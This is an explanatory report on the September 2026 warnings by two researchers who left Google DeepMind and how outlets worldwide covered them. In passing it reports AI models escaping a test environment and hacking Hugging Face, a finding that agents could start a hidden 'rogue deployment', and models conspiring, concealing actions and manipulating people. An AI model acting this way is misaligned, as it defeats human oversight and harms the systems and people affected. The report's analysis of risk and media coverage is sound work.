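# Worldwide media coverage and political reactions to the September 2026 Google DeepMind departures

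## What did Chughtai and Engels say, and what had happened before they spoke?

In September 2026, two researchers who had recently left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted separate warnings about AI on X. Josh Engels wrote on 12 September that AI systems could cause "immense harm" within five years. Two days later, Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI could kill everyone. Reuters and AFP reported Chughtai's warning worldwide, and some newspapers covered the two departures as one story. Both agencies' reports also mentioned Donald Trump's dismissal of AI fears as a hoax.

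Chughtai, a mathematician by training, was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile dates his departure to July 2026. He then joined BlueDot Impact, which AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) describes as a non-profit that provides training on artificial intelligence.

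Engels was a research scientist on the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team. *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile at the AI safety training programme MATS, lists his subjects there as post-training science (the study of how developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of data) and alignment stress testing (trying to make a model's good behaviour break down). It also lists him as a former doctoral student in the physicist Max Tegmark's group, where he worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

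Engels announced in a post that he had left three weeks earlier, so around 22 August, to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* for India's Free Press Journal, and *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, both report this and add that he had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI.

Engels posted before Chughtai spoke, although many English-language reports appeared only on 15 September and put Chughtai first. X gives every post a number that encodes the time of posting, and the number in the link that Kanchwala supplies corresponds to the evening of 12 September, UTC. In Brazil, *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança e alerta para riscos* (Fraga, 2026) reported the story on 13 September, a day before Chughtai said anything. Both men had left their jobs before the resignation at Anthropic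 that made AI safety front-page news that month, but they did not explain their departures publicly until mid-September.

Alex Turner also left Google DeepMind on principle, objecting to the weak restrictions in Google's contract with the Pentagon, as he explained in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Chughtai and Engels were instead worried about the technology itself and the speed of its development.

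### Alignment, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Both posts rely mainly on the ideas of alignment, superintelligence and frontier labs. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and act in human interests; a misaligned system pursues other goals. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, are working towards it.

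Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human work. Part of this already happens. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that AI had become good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development, speeding up the people who do it (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). Clark writes elsewhere that the full process would start with a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

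Recursive self-improvement is an ordinary research topic at Google DeepMind, the two men's former employer. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a scientist there published two months after the warnings, lists it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models trained on more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents. Safety researchers worry about self-improvement because each generation of systems shapes the next, so a flaw in one may pass to its successors, and people have fewer chances to catch it.

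### From the Hugging Face incident to the slowdown call

Concern inside the industry had been building for months. METR had spent the spring examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Around 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had also signed a statement on automated AI development. Clark reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it.

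In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment meant to confine them, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chughtai left Google DeepMind the same month, though none of the reports connects the two events.

On Saturday 5 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". In *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay*, Parekh (2026) called it the most candid account from a frontier lab that year of what its builders think they are building. Parekh thought the essay expressed a fear that labs are racing to build self-improving systems that nobody will be able to control.

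Jacob Coxon's post followed on Monday 7 September. He resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation the next day, and Parekh quotes Coxon's estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already."

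Coxon's argument was narrower than these lines suggest. According to the summary in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He left the industry altogether, so no rival lab stood to gain from what he said.

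Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, was an awkward target for this charge. It had a reputation for caution and had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension," as Huamani (2026) noted for the Associated Press. She also noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with each other and with Chinese developers.

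Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then backed Coxon up, replying on X on 8 September, "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon had described what other people believed, and Hubinger, who still worked at the company, confirmed that he was one of them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. His figure is a personal estimate about systems that do not exist yet, and no experiment or frequency data could produce it.

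By Thursday 10 September the subject had spread beyond the specialist press. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that earlier warnings had had little effect, but the Hugging Face incident and a run of AI breakthroughs had since made people readier to react to a fairly ordinary safety resignation. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly round-up on the forum LessWrong, gave a similar account from the perspective of people worried about AI. It said that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to do so.

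Merchant (2026), a critic of the technology industry, was not persuaded. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, he stated flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race. He thought that what the large companies are already doing is bad enough, and that the extinction scare might increase opposition to them.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the slowdown call. In an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" he asked for slower development of advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to IT之家, he proposed that

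- independent evaluators get access to frontier systems,
- the leading companies coordinate with governments,
- and broader international cooperation follow in time.

Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call, as did Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. AFP reported that they backed the sentiment, which falls well short of committing to slow down.

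### Engels: immense harm within five years

Engels posted on the same day as Amodei. He began with his decision to move, which had surprised some of his friends and family. He had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind, but he moved because he believed the stakes were so high.

Engels wrote that all of the companies are working on superintelligence and mean to reach it through recursive self-improvement. In Kanchwala's paraphrase, he thought a safe version of that process could bring enormous benefits. But he argued that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe enough for it, and that starting the process with a misaligned system could end in catastrophe.

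As evidence, he cited recent incidents in which AI models had reportedly conspired with each other, broken into companies' systems, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. He conceded that none was especially dangerous on its own, but he thought they showed that present systems are not aligned well enough to be trusted with building their successors. That is easier to defend than a claim that the incidents were near-disasters. A critic would have to argue either that developers will fix such behaviour before AI systems start building their successors, or that AI systems will not start doing so soon.

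Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports his forecast that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, a phrase most outlets would go on to associate with him. He gave no percentage. According to Kanchwala, he called the chance real but hard to quantify, and high enough to make this the most pressing problem in the world. IT之家 describes his view of the probability with a Chinese phrase that means "frighteningly high".

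At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training, test whether existing safeguards are good enough, and find out whether the industry is on course to solve alignment. He told the industry that "we need more time", in IT之家's version, and that the abilities of models should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control them.

### Chughtai: "the potential to kill us all"

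Chughtai posted on X and LinkedIn on Monday 14 September. He said he had recently resigned from Google DeepMind, then wrote the sentence that made the news, "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all". He added that "we might be running out of time" to prevent it. His wording closely follows Coxon's from a week earlier, including the word "earnestly", which Hubinger had also repeated in his reply. Chughtai stated the belief as his own, whereas Coxon had attributed it to the people building AI.

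He then set out his reasons, starting with speed. The systems he met when he entered the field in early 2022 were far less capable than today's, and he called the pace since then staggering. A measure that METR maintains gives an idea of the scale. METR takes a set of tasks, records how long a skilled person needs for each, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half of the time. Clark listed the results in May:

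| Year | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | about 12 hours |

That is a more than 1,400-fold increase in four years. The figures support Chughtai's claim about speed, but they do not measure danger, and a system that fails half the time is still unreliable.

His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. Kanchwala paraphrases him as calling it emblematic of the risks that a misaligned future superintelligence would pose. AFP quotes him as saying that a loss of control could lead to "the permanent disempowerment or death of humanity." Permanent disempowerment would include a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters.

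The incident showed that models could leave an environment built to hold them and then break into someone else's systems, but that alone does not support the conclusion. Ending humanity would take a much more capable system that is also misaligned, and Chughtai's third point concerns whether such a system would be misaligned. "Frontier AI capabilities are improving much faster than our understanding of AI alignment," he wrote, and "we are not on track to solve alignment in time." He argued that researchers still know very little about how to train an AI system to reliably pursue what people want. Progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, so this part of his argument rests largely on his judgement as someone who had done the research.

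Chughtai wrote in his post that he thought people could navigate the arrival of advanced AI safely if companies coordinated "to avoid this manic race", accepted more transparency and slowed down. "We need to pace AI development to a speed that society can handle," Reuters quotes him as writing, so that people can deal with new risks before extreme harm occurs. His former boss had endorsed much the same approach two days earlier. Chughtai himself planned to help more people work effectively on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, which fits his move to BlueDot Impact.

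### How far the two warnings differ

Within one week four people from inside the industry had made forecasts that sound alike and are not the same.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Likelihood | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 7 September | AI kills everyone | "Could", as the belief of those building AI | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, 8 September | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Ten years |
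| Engels, 12 September | Immense harm | High, without a figure | Five years |
| Chughtai, 14 September | AI kills everyone | "Has the potential", without a figure | No year reported |

Chughtai spoke of human extinction but said only that it had the potential to happen, which could mean a probability of 50% or of 1%. None of Reuters, AFP or Kanchwala reports a year by which he expected it. Engels made a stronger claim about likelihood and timing, but his phrase "immense harm" could mean extinction or a disaster that most people survive. Neither man claimed a high chance of human extinction within five years, though combining their statements could give that impression.

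Their concerns also differed in scope. Engels was concerned about companies letting AI systems build their successors, and his evidence bears on whether today's models are fit to do that. His main worry would shrink if the labs held off or learned to do it safely. He had joined an organisation whose evaluations could eventually show whether he was right. Chughtai was extremely concerned about the default course of the technology as a whole, including the race among companies that drives it, and he addressed his demands to those companies.

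## How did a post on X become a worldwide story?

Chughtai posted at about 20:14 UTC on Monday 14 September, according to the timestamp in the post's ID on X. Nine hours later a news site in Singapore was carrying a Reuters report about it. Within two days the warning had also appeared on sites in Pakistan, South Africa, Jamaica and Uganda, and on the website of a radio station in Peoria, Illinois.

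These outlets each published one of two wire stories instead of reporting on the post themselves. Reuters wrote one in Bengaluru, and AFP put out the other from New York. A news agency writes a wire story once and supplies it to its subscribers, who can run it whole, cut it, or add their own headline and pictures.

Attention was already high before Chughtai spoke. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on 9 September that Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views on X. Fewer people than that read it, since one person can account for several views, but a news agency could still expect its subscribers to want a follow-up. Chughtai also invited the comparison with Coxon when he wrote "I too am extremely concerned," in a passage that neither agency quoted.

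### The Reuters story

Rhea Rose Abraham and Shubham Kalia reported the story for Reuters, and Janane Venkatraman edited it. Chughtai posted at 1:44 in the morning, Bengaluru time, and the story was out by 10:48.

The article has ten short paragraphs. The first introduces "a former Google DeepMind employee" as the latest AI researcher to warn that the technology could "kill all humans". The next two turn to researchers from a different company, covering Coxon's resignation and then Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Chughtai is first named in the fourth, along with two sentences from his post. This order gives the context that made the post news, but a hurried reader could easily attribute the 10% estimate to Chughtai, who never gave that figure.

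Reuters did most of its own checking in the fifth paragraph of its story. Chughtai had written only that he "recently resigned". Reuters took the July date from his LinkedIn profile and added that he had co-authored research papers while at Google DeepMind. The papers are better evidence that he did the work he described, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles, but neither source is evidence for or against his warning.

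After a line on Google's silence, the story covers Amodei's call for a slowdown and the "rare backing" it won from Musk and Altman. The next two paragraphs give Chughtai's remedy of coordination between companies and a slower pace. The last paragraph reports in one sentence that Trump had dismissed the warnings.

News agencies usually put the essential facts first so that subscribers can shorten a story from the bottom. Trump's dismissal came at the end, so it was the easiest part to cut, but the Peoria station and two Pakistani outlets, The Express Tribune and Dunya News, all kept it.

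In its story, Reuters left out Chughtai's main reasons. It did not mention the Hugging Face incident or his argument that work on alignment is falling behind, or say where he went next.

### The AFP story

The Jamaica Observer had AFP's story on its site by 17:56 UTC on Tuesday 15 September, almost 22 hours after the post and more than 12 hours after the Reuters story reached Singapore. AFP may have sent it to subscribers somewhat earlier.

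The AFP text opens in much the same way as the Reuters one. It begins with an unnamed former employee who fears that people could lose control of AI, quotes him on its "potential to kill us all", and places him among a growing number of worried insiders. But AFP names Chughtai in the second paragraph, gives Coxon much less space, and does not mention Hubinger or his percentage.

AFP devotes the middle of the story to Chughtai's reasoning. It describes the Hugging Face incident and quotes what he concluded from it. It also quotes him on alignment, briefly explains the term for general readers, and mentions BlueDot Impact and his training in mathematics.

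Later in its story, AFP writes that technology leaders spoke out because of the incident and the "advent" of "autonomous recursive improvement", its name for recursive self-improvement. "Advent" suggests that AI already improves itself without people, which goes further than Clark's account in May of AI speeding up human researchers. Earlier, AFP credits Coxon's statement with prompting the chief executives to weigh in. Both explanations could be true, but AFP does not say how much each contributed.

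AFP's list of those who supported Amodei's call includes Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, where Chughtai had worked. Reuters names only Musk and Altman as supporters.

AFP also ends with the opposition and gives it more space, with one sentence on Trump and then three paragraphs on Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called such predictions irresponsible. AFP does not present either man as responding specifically to Chughtai. Huang spoke at a conference on the same Monday, but AFP does not say at what time.

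AFP reports why Chughtai was worried but not what he wanted done. The only call for slower development in its story comes from Amodei, so someone who read only AFP might think Chughtai had no proposal. Reuters reports his proposal but little about why he thought it necessary.

### Google's response

Reuters asked Google for comment and reported that the company had not replied "outside regular business hours". When the story reached Singapore, it was 6:18 a.m. at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and 10:18 p.m. on Monday at Google's in California. The lack of a reply at that hour is very weak evidence of how the company regarded the warning.

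Dunya News was still carrying the line at midday UTC (1 p.m. in London), and its readers could not tell that the request dated from the night before. By the time AFP's story appeared in Jamaica, London had been through a full working day and California was at work again, but AFP does not mention approaching Google.

There is no known later comment from Google on Chughtai's post. Hassabis backed the call for a slowdown before Chughtai posted, so his support was not a response to the post.

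### Two texts on many sites

The copies below show how widely the two stories spread. The times come from the outlets' pages, converted to UTC where the time zone is clear.

| Outlet | Place | Wire story | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | Singapore | Reuters | 15 September, 05:18 |
| 93.3 The Drive | Peoria, Illinois | Reuters | 15 September, before 10:30 |
| The Express Tribune | Pakistan | Reuters | 15 September, 11:33 |
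| Dunya News | Pakistan | Reuters | 15 September, 12:00 (last update) |
| Daily Maverick | South Africa | Reuters | 15 September, 12:59 |
| Jamaica Observer | Jamaica | AFP | 15 September, 17:56 |
| New Vision | Uganda | AFP | 16 September, 16:15 (time zone not given) |

All five sites that subscribe to Reuters kept its headline, and both AFP subscribers kept AFP's, though the seven sites were spread across three continents. Their changes to the text were mostly minor.

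The Peoria station, which plays classic hits, had the story up before its overnight programme ended at 5:30 a.m. local time. The story appeared beside other recent news items, on Chinese factory output and a border dispute between Cambodia and Thailand. That looks like an automatic feed, in which case the story may have appeared without anyone at the station choosing it or even reading it.

The Express Tribune edited Reuters' text the most. It wrote a new subheading around the phrase "default trajectory", which comes from Chughtai's post, not the Reuters report. It also embedded that post and linked the word "hoax" to Trump's post on Truth Social. Its readers could therefore check two of the original statements from the page, unlike readers in Peoria.

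Dunya News put a summary line about Coxon above Reuters' text, directly under a headline about an unnamed former Google DeepMind researcher. Someone who read no further could reasonably conclude that Coxon was that researcher. Daily Maverick illustrated its copy with a photograph of Catherine Pollard, Google DeepMind's director of impact, at a conference in London in May, though she plays no part in the story. New Vision used an AFP chart about whether people trust AI companies with their personal data. The byline on its site lists "AFP" as a journalist at New Vision, which could make agency copy look like the paper's own work.

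Republication of this kind is common, and it lets small newsrooms carry foreign news they could not report themselves. A long list of similar headlines therefore shows that the warning was available to readers in many countries and that some editors thought it worth running. It is not evidence that many newsrooms separately examined the warning and found it credible. Reuters and AFP did the reporting, working mainly from what Chughtai had posted. Neither reports interviewing him or quotes an independent safety researcher assessing his argument.

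Even Reuters and AFP may not have worked entirely independently. Both headlines use the words "adds to", and AFP's story came out half a day after Reuters's. But two newsrooms could easily choose that phrase independently a week after Coxon's resignation, so the shared wording doesn't prove a connection.

Some outlets wrote their own versions, which are harder to classify. In Pakistan, The News International published Hafsa Naeem Baig's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) at 07:43 UTC, about two and a half hours after the first Reuters copy. The wording is the newspaper's own, but Baig could have worked from the post, from Reuters or from both.

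In Russia, Life.ru followed at 10:48 UTC with *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) ("AI safety expert left Google DeepMind out of fear for humanity"). The report gives July as the month he left, a detail Reuters had taken from LinkedIn. Life.ru may have taken the month from the Reuters story, though its text does not otherwise look copied, and a Russian reporter could have checked the same LinkedIn profile.

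Nobody seems to have published a count of how many outlets ran either wire story or how many people read them. The 110 million figure measures views of Coxon's post and doesn't measure coverage of Chughtai. The articles compared here are a selection found through web searches, which favour free sites over print, broadcasts and paywalled pages. Outlets that received the Reuters story and decided against running it would not appear. The selection can show that the story reached a given country by a given time, but not what share of the world's press ran it.

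### Engels without a wire story

The full texts of both wire stories leave out Josh Engels, his departure and his forecast of "immense harm", although he had posted first. Readers of outlets that simply ran one of the two texts learned of only one departure.

Some outlets covered Engels, but each had to write its own report or take one from a source other than these two stories. IT之家 uploaded its report through an account on the self-publishing platform of Phoenix, a Chinese portal, so the report also reached readers outside IT之家's own site. It was on Phoenix by 12:33 UTC on 13 September, more than 31 hours before Chughtai posted. The Brazilian report also came out on 13 September.

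Most of the Indian coverage came later and close together. Hindustan Times published a story on Engels alone at 06:27 UTC on 15 September. Nai Dunia (2026) followed in Hindi at 08:52, with a headline about whether AI is slipping out of human control, and Mathrubhumi's *ഭീഷണി വളരെ വലുത്* (2026) followed in Malayalam at 09:38. By then Engels's post was more than two days old. The Reuters story on Chughtai had come out that morning and may have prompted editors to look for others who had left Google DeepMind, though none of the three outlets gives that as its reason.

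Engels probably got much less coverage outside India, China and Brazil because the news agencies didn't run a story about him, but his timing and wording also hurt him. He posted on a Saturday, the same day Amodei called for a slowdown, and a chief executive asking his own industry to slow down was bigger news. "Immense harm" also makes a weaker headline than a threat to kill everyone. These disadvantages may be why the agencies didn't cover him, so it is hard to say how much the lack of an agency story itself reduced his coverage.

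It also affected which argument spread. Engels's case rested on the danger of recursive self-improvement. Reuters does not mention the idea, and AFP mentions it only to explain why industry leaders had spoken up. Both men and both arguments appeared together only in articles that outlets wrote themselves, such as Kanchwala's for the Free Press Journal in Mumbai.

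## How did Indian and Pakistani outlets frame the warnings?

Indian outlets often featured Josh Engels, whom both wire stories left out. Seven Indian outlets published eight stories about the warnings on 15 and 16 September. Four led with Engels, two led with Chughtai and two put both men in the headline. In Pakistan, two sites ran the Reuters text, and The News International wrote its own story, which covered only Chughtai.

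The Indian stories appeared in English, Hindi, Punjabi, Malayalam and Bengali. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* (2026) covered Chughtai, and the paper published a separate story on Engels an hour later. Punjabi Jagran's *ਟੈੱਕ ਜਗਤ 'ਚ ਮਚੀ ਖਲਬਲੀ* (2026) led with Engels. Sangbad Pratidin's *‘এআই আমাদের মেরে ফেলবে’* (2026), in Bengali, reported that two researchers had quit. The business news site Moneycontrol Hindi published *AI का ऐसा डर* (2026) a day later and led with Chughtai.

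The headlines below are in English, some of them shortened.

| Outlet | Section | Headline | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press Journal (English) | Tech | "'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All': Two Google DeepMind Researchers Quit" | Both |
| Hindustan Times (English) | Trending | "Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post" | Chughtai |
| Hindustan Times (English) | Trending | "Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'" | Engels |
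| Punjabi Jagran (Punjabi) | Technology | Stir in the tech world: Google's chief AI scientist quits, reveals big secrets about AI's dangers | Engels |
| Nai Dunia (Hindi) | World | Is AI slipping out of our control? Former Google researcher's grave warning to the world | Engels |
| Mathrubhumi (Malayalam) | Technology | "The threat is very great": resignations from AI companies continue, safety expert leaves Google DeepMind | Engels |
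| Sangbad Pratidin (Bengali) | Lifestyle, Tech | "AI will kill us": two Google researchers quit with a terrible claim! | Both |
| Moneycontrol Hindi (Hindi) | Trends | Such fear of AI that a Google DeepMind researcher quit his job: find out why | Chughtai |
| The News International (English, Pakistan) | Technology | "Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity" | Chughtai |

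Sangbad Pratidin ran the warning in its lifestyle section, where it keeps its technology news alongside fashion, food and travel, so the placement doesn't show that its editors thought the warning trivial. Hindustan Times has a technology section but put both stories in Trending, perhaps because the news had begun as posts on social media.

### The double resignation

Kanchwala's article in the Free Press Journal opens with Coxon, who had raised the alarm only days before, then covers Chughtai and Engels under separate subheadings. It includes the reasons for Chughtai's concern, which Reuters had mostly left out, and the remedy he proposed, which AFP had left out, so it explains his argument more fully than either wire story.

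The headline attributes the warning less clearly than the article does. It puts Chughtai's sentence about AI killing everyone next to the news that two researchers had quit, so someone who read only the headline would probably attribute the sentence to both men. Sangbad Pratidin went further, reporting in its headline that both men left their jobs claiming that AI "will" kill us. The page's English title attributes the claim to Chughtai alone and uses "can". Engels had warned of "immense harm", and none of these outlets quotes him as predicting human extinction.

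Reporting the two departures together also made them look more sudden than they were. Chughtai had left in July, but Hindustan Times called his message an "exit post". Engels had left in late August. Kanchwala reports that Engels had left three weeks earlier but gives no date for Chughtai. The two men posted two days apart, and none of the reports suggests that they planned their announcements together.

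The Free Press Journal was already covering departures from AI companies. In July it published Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026), on Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, which around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed. It also covered Coxon's resignation, and Kanchwala links to that story in the first line of the one on Chughtai and Engels. Two more departures were therefore an obvious subject for the newspaper, whether or not a news agency had covered both.

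### Engels as the main story

Engels's phrase "immense harm" is vaguer than a threat to kill everyone, and the headlines that led with him used other wording to make his warning sound urgent. Hindustan Times kept his phrase but added "grim warning". Punjabi Jagran's headline called him Google's chief AI scientist and promised "big secrets", though he had been a research scientist on one of the company's safety teams and had made his case in a public post. The article under that headline correctly says he had worked on the AGI safety team.

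Punjabi Jagran also opens with Coxon's warning, and introduces Engels as another safety researcher to leave a big lab.

According to the same article, Engels thought that current models were becoming less aligned over time. That is a stronger claim than saying they are not aligned well enough to build their successors. The recent failures he listed could support the weaker claim, but they cannot establish a trend without comparable measurements from earlier models.

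Nai Dunia mentions neither Coxon nor Chughtai, so its story focuses less on a revolt inside the industry than on what Engels thought could go wrong, above all with recursive self-improvement.

Nai Dunia also gives Engels's remedy a prominent place, listing his suggestion to slow development for the sake of safety among the three points above the text. The last part of the article explains that he wanted AI development to continue at a pace that safety researchers could match, rather than halt completely. He also wanted more independent organisations like METR to hold AI companies to account. Engels had a stake in that idea, since he had just joined METR, but he had also turned down jobs at two of the companies that such organisations would examine. Nai Dunia quotes neither a sceptic nor Google.

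Mathrubhumi focused on the departures themselves. It opened its story by saying that experts continue to resign from the world's leading AI companies, and treated it as notable that they are leaving with strong warnings. Engels is its main example. Several people had left by then, but for different reasons, and Turner had left over a military contract. A run of resignations is a reason to look into what is happening at these companies, but it doesn't show that the people leaving agree with each other, or that those who stayed disagree with them.

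### Where the Indian reports came from

The outlets probably gave Engels much of this attention because they worked directly from X. Kanchwala links to both men's posts and includes personal details from Engels's, such as how his friends and family were surprised. Punjabi Jagran also cites Engels's post. Hindustan Times used a portrait of Engels with a file name in X's format for profile pictures, which suggests that someone at the paper had looked at his account.

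The timing also fits with Kanchwala having worked without the Reuters story. Kanchwala's article was on the Free Press Journal's site by 10:39 a.m. Indian time on 15 September, nine minutes before the earliest known copy of the Reuters story appeared in Singapore. Reuters may have sent its story to subscribers a little earlier, so the timing isn't proof. But Reuters could not have supplied the half of the article that deals with Engels.

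Engels posted at about 3:15 on Sunday morning, Indian time, a poor time to get a newsroom's attention. Chughtai posted in the early hours of Tuesday, a working day, and Indian reporters who followed up his warning on X could easily have come across Engels's earlier one. That would explain why Engels's post became news in several Indian languages two days late.

Some of the coverage may have come from other articles, though. Punjabi Jagran and Nai Dunia belong to the same publishing group and explain recursive self-improvement in almost the same words. Punjabi Jagran's account also resembles one that IT之家 published in China on 13 September. Both connect Engels to Coxon, and both stress that the individual incidents matter less than what they indicate about increasingly capable systems. The two outlets could have drawn on the same earlier report or each summarised the same post. Either way,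 the four Indian stories that led with Engels were not all reported independently.

### Chughtai without Engels

Moneycontrol Hindi's headline described a man so afraid of AI that he left his job, and invited readers to find out why. Its summary gave a sober answer, that the technology is advancing quickly while research into its safety and control is not keeping up. Reuters had omitted this argument. Neither the headline nor the summary included the phrase about human extinction that had made Chughtai's post world news.

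The News International stayed much closer to Reuters. Its reporter, Hafsa Naeem Baig, gives the July departure date from LinkedIn and mentions that Chughtai had co-authored research papers, both of which Reuters had reported. She also includes Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the slowdown call. Like Reuters, she leaves out the Hugging Face incident and ends with Trump. Reuters was probably her main source, which would also explain why she doesn't mention Engels. According to her profile on the site, she is an entertainment reporter who specialises in Korean dramas, so an agency story would be a natural starting point for her.

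Baig did change the emphasis. She places Chughtai in "a growing chorus of whistleblowers" and writes that several researchers at competing labs had recently resigned over safety, though she names only Coxon. Hubinger, the other Anthropic researcher in her article, still worked there. She also gives more prominence than Reuters did to the proposed remedy, a coordinated global slowdown. Her subheading includes the call for one, and she quotes Chughtai on it later in the article.

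She describes political reactions as "deeply polarized", but the only politician she names is Trump, who is also the only opponent of the warnings in her article. She leaves out Reuters' line that Google had not replied.

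## How did outlets in Greece, France, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and elsewhere frame them?

Ten articles from Greece, Cyprus, Morocco, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, China and the French-language technology press are all about Bilal Chughtai. Their headlines and summaries don't mention Josh Engels, whom several Indian outlets had put first. Nine of the headlines mention Google but none mentions Chughtai by name, probably because few readers knew who he was and the warning mattered because he had worked at Google.

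The articles differ mainly in how much of his argument they kept and whether they mentioned anyone who disagreed.

### China

The earliest of the ten, *又一位研究员发布离职警告* (2026), came from the technology desk of Phoenix, the Chinese portal that had carried IT之家's report on Engels two days before. The headline means "Another researcher issues a resignation warning. Former Google employee: AI may kill everyone". The article appeared at 04:22 UTC on 15 September, almost an hour before the earliest known copy of the Reuters story.

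Phoenix credits Bloomberg, so at least three international news agencies covered Chughtai. Bloomberg may well have been the first.

Phoenix quotes Chughtai's main sentence and then discusses Coxon, whom it calls an ordinary AI developer. It also covers Amodei's essay, which it says ran to 3,800 words, and the rare unity Altman and Musk showed in backing it. It reports that Chughtai was optimistic that AI could still develop safely and that his next job would be devoted to this, but it omits his conditions, that companies coordinate and slow down. This makes him seem more hopeful than he was. Readers who knew English could find the conditions in the screenshot of his post that Phoenix included.

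Phoenix mentions no opponents of the warnings. It ends by reporting that Google had not immediately responded to a request for comment, but the article appeared at 5:22 a.m. London time.

### Greece and Cyprus

In Greece, the technology site Techgear presented Chughtai's departure as another high-profile resignation. The news site Madata gave more emphasis to the reaction in its article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα μπορούσε να μας σκοτώσει όλους* (Kosma, 2026), whose headline translates as "'Artificial intelligence could kill us all': former Google DeepMind executive's warnings shock". Neither the headline nor the text says who was shocked.

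Madata took the shock in its headline from another Greek site, Newsbeast, which Kosma credits. The web address of Newsbeast's article contains nearly the same headline, with shocking "predictions" about the "bleak future of AI". Madata toned it down by changing the predictions to warnings and dropping the bleak future.

About an hour and a half later, the Cypriot newspaper Politis published *Παραιτήθηκε από την Google DeepMind και προειδοποιεί* (2026), "He resigned from Google DeepMind and warns: 'AI could kill us all'". The two articles share a source, probably a Greek version of AFP's report. They print the same Greek translation of Chughtai's main sentence, with the same mistake about how much time he thought was left, and insert the same bracketed word into another of his quotations. Politis also gives its facts in much the same order as AFP: Coxon and BlueDot Impact, the Hugging Face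 incident, Chughtai's training in mathematics, and the executives who backed Amodei.

Even so, Madata states the warning more strongly than Politis. Politis writes that AI is becoming more powerful and difficult to control. Madata writes that control is becoming almost impossible, and attributes this claim to Chughtai, who had said only that the problem was still unsolved.

Neither site reports what Chughtai wanted done, a gap they share with AFP's English story.

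Both Greek-language articles report opposition to the warnings. Politis mentions that Trump dismissed them as a hoax and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's computing hardware, also disputed them. Madata leaves Huang out. Its closing section, on "different approaches", sets Trump against the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who wanted limits on AI. That makes the disagreement look like one between politicians, and readers would not learn that anyone in the industry disputed the warnings.

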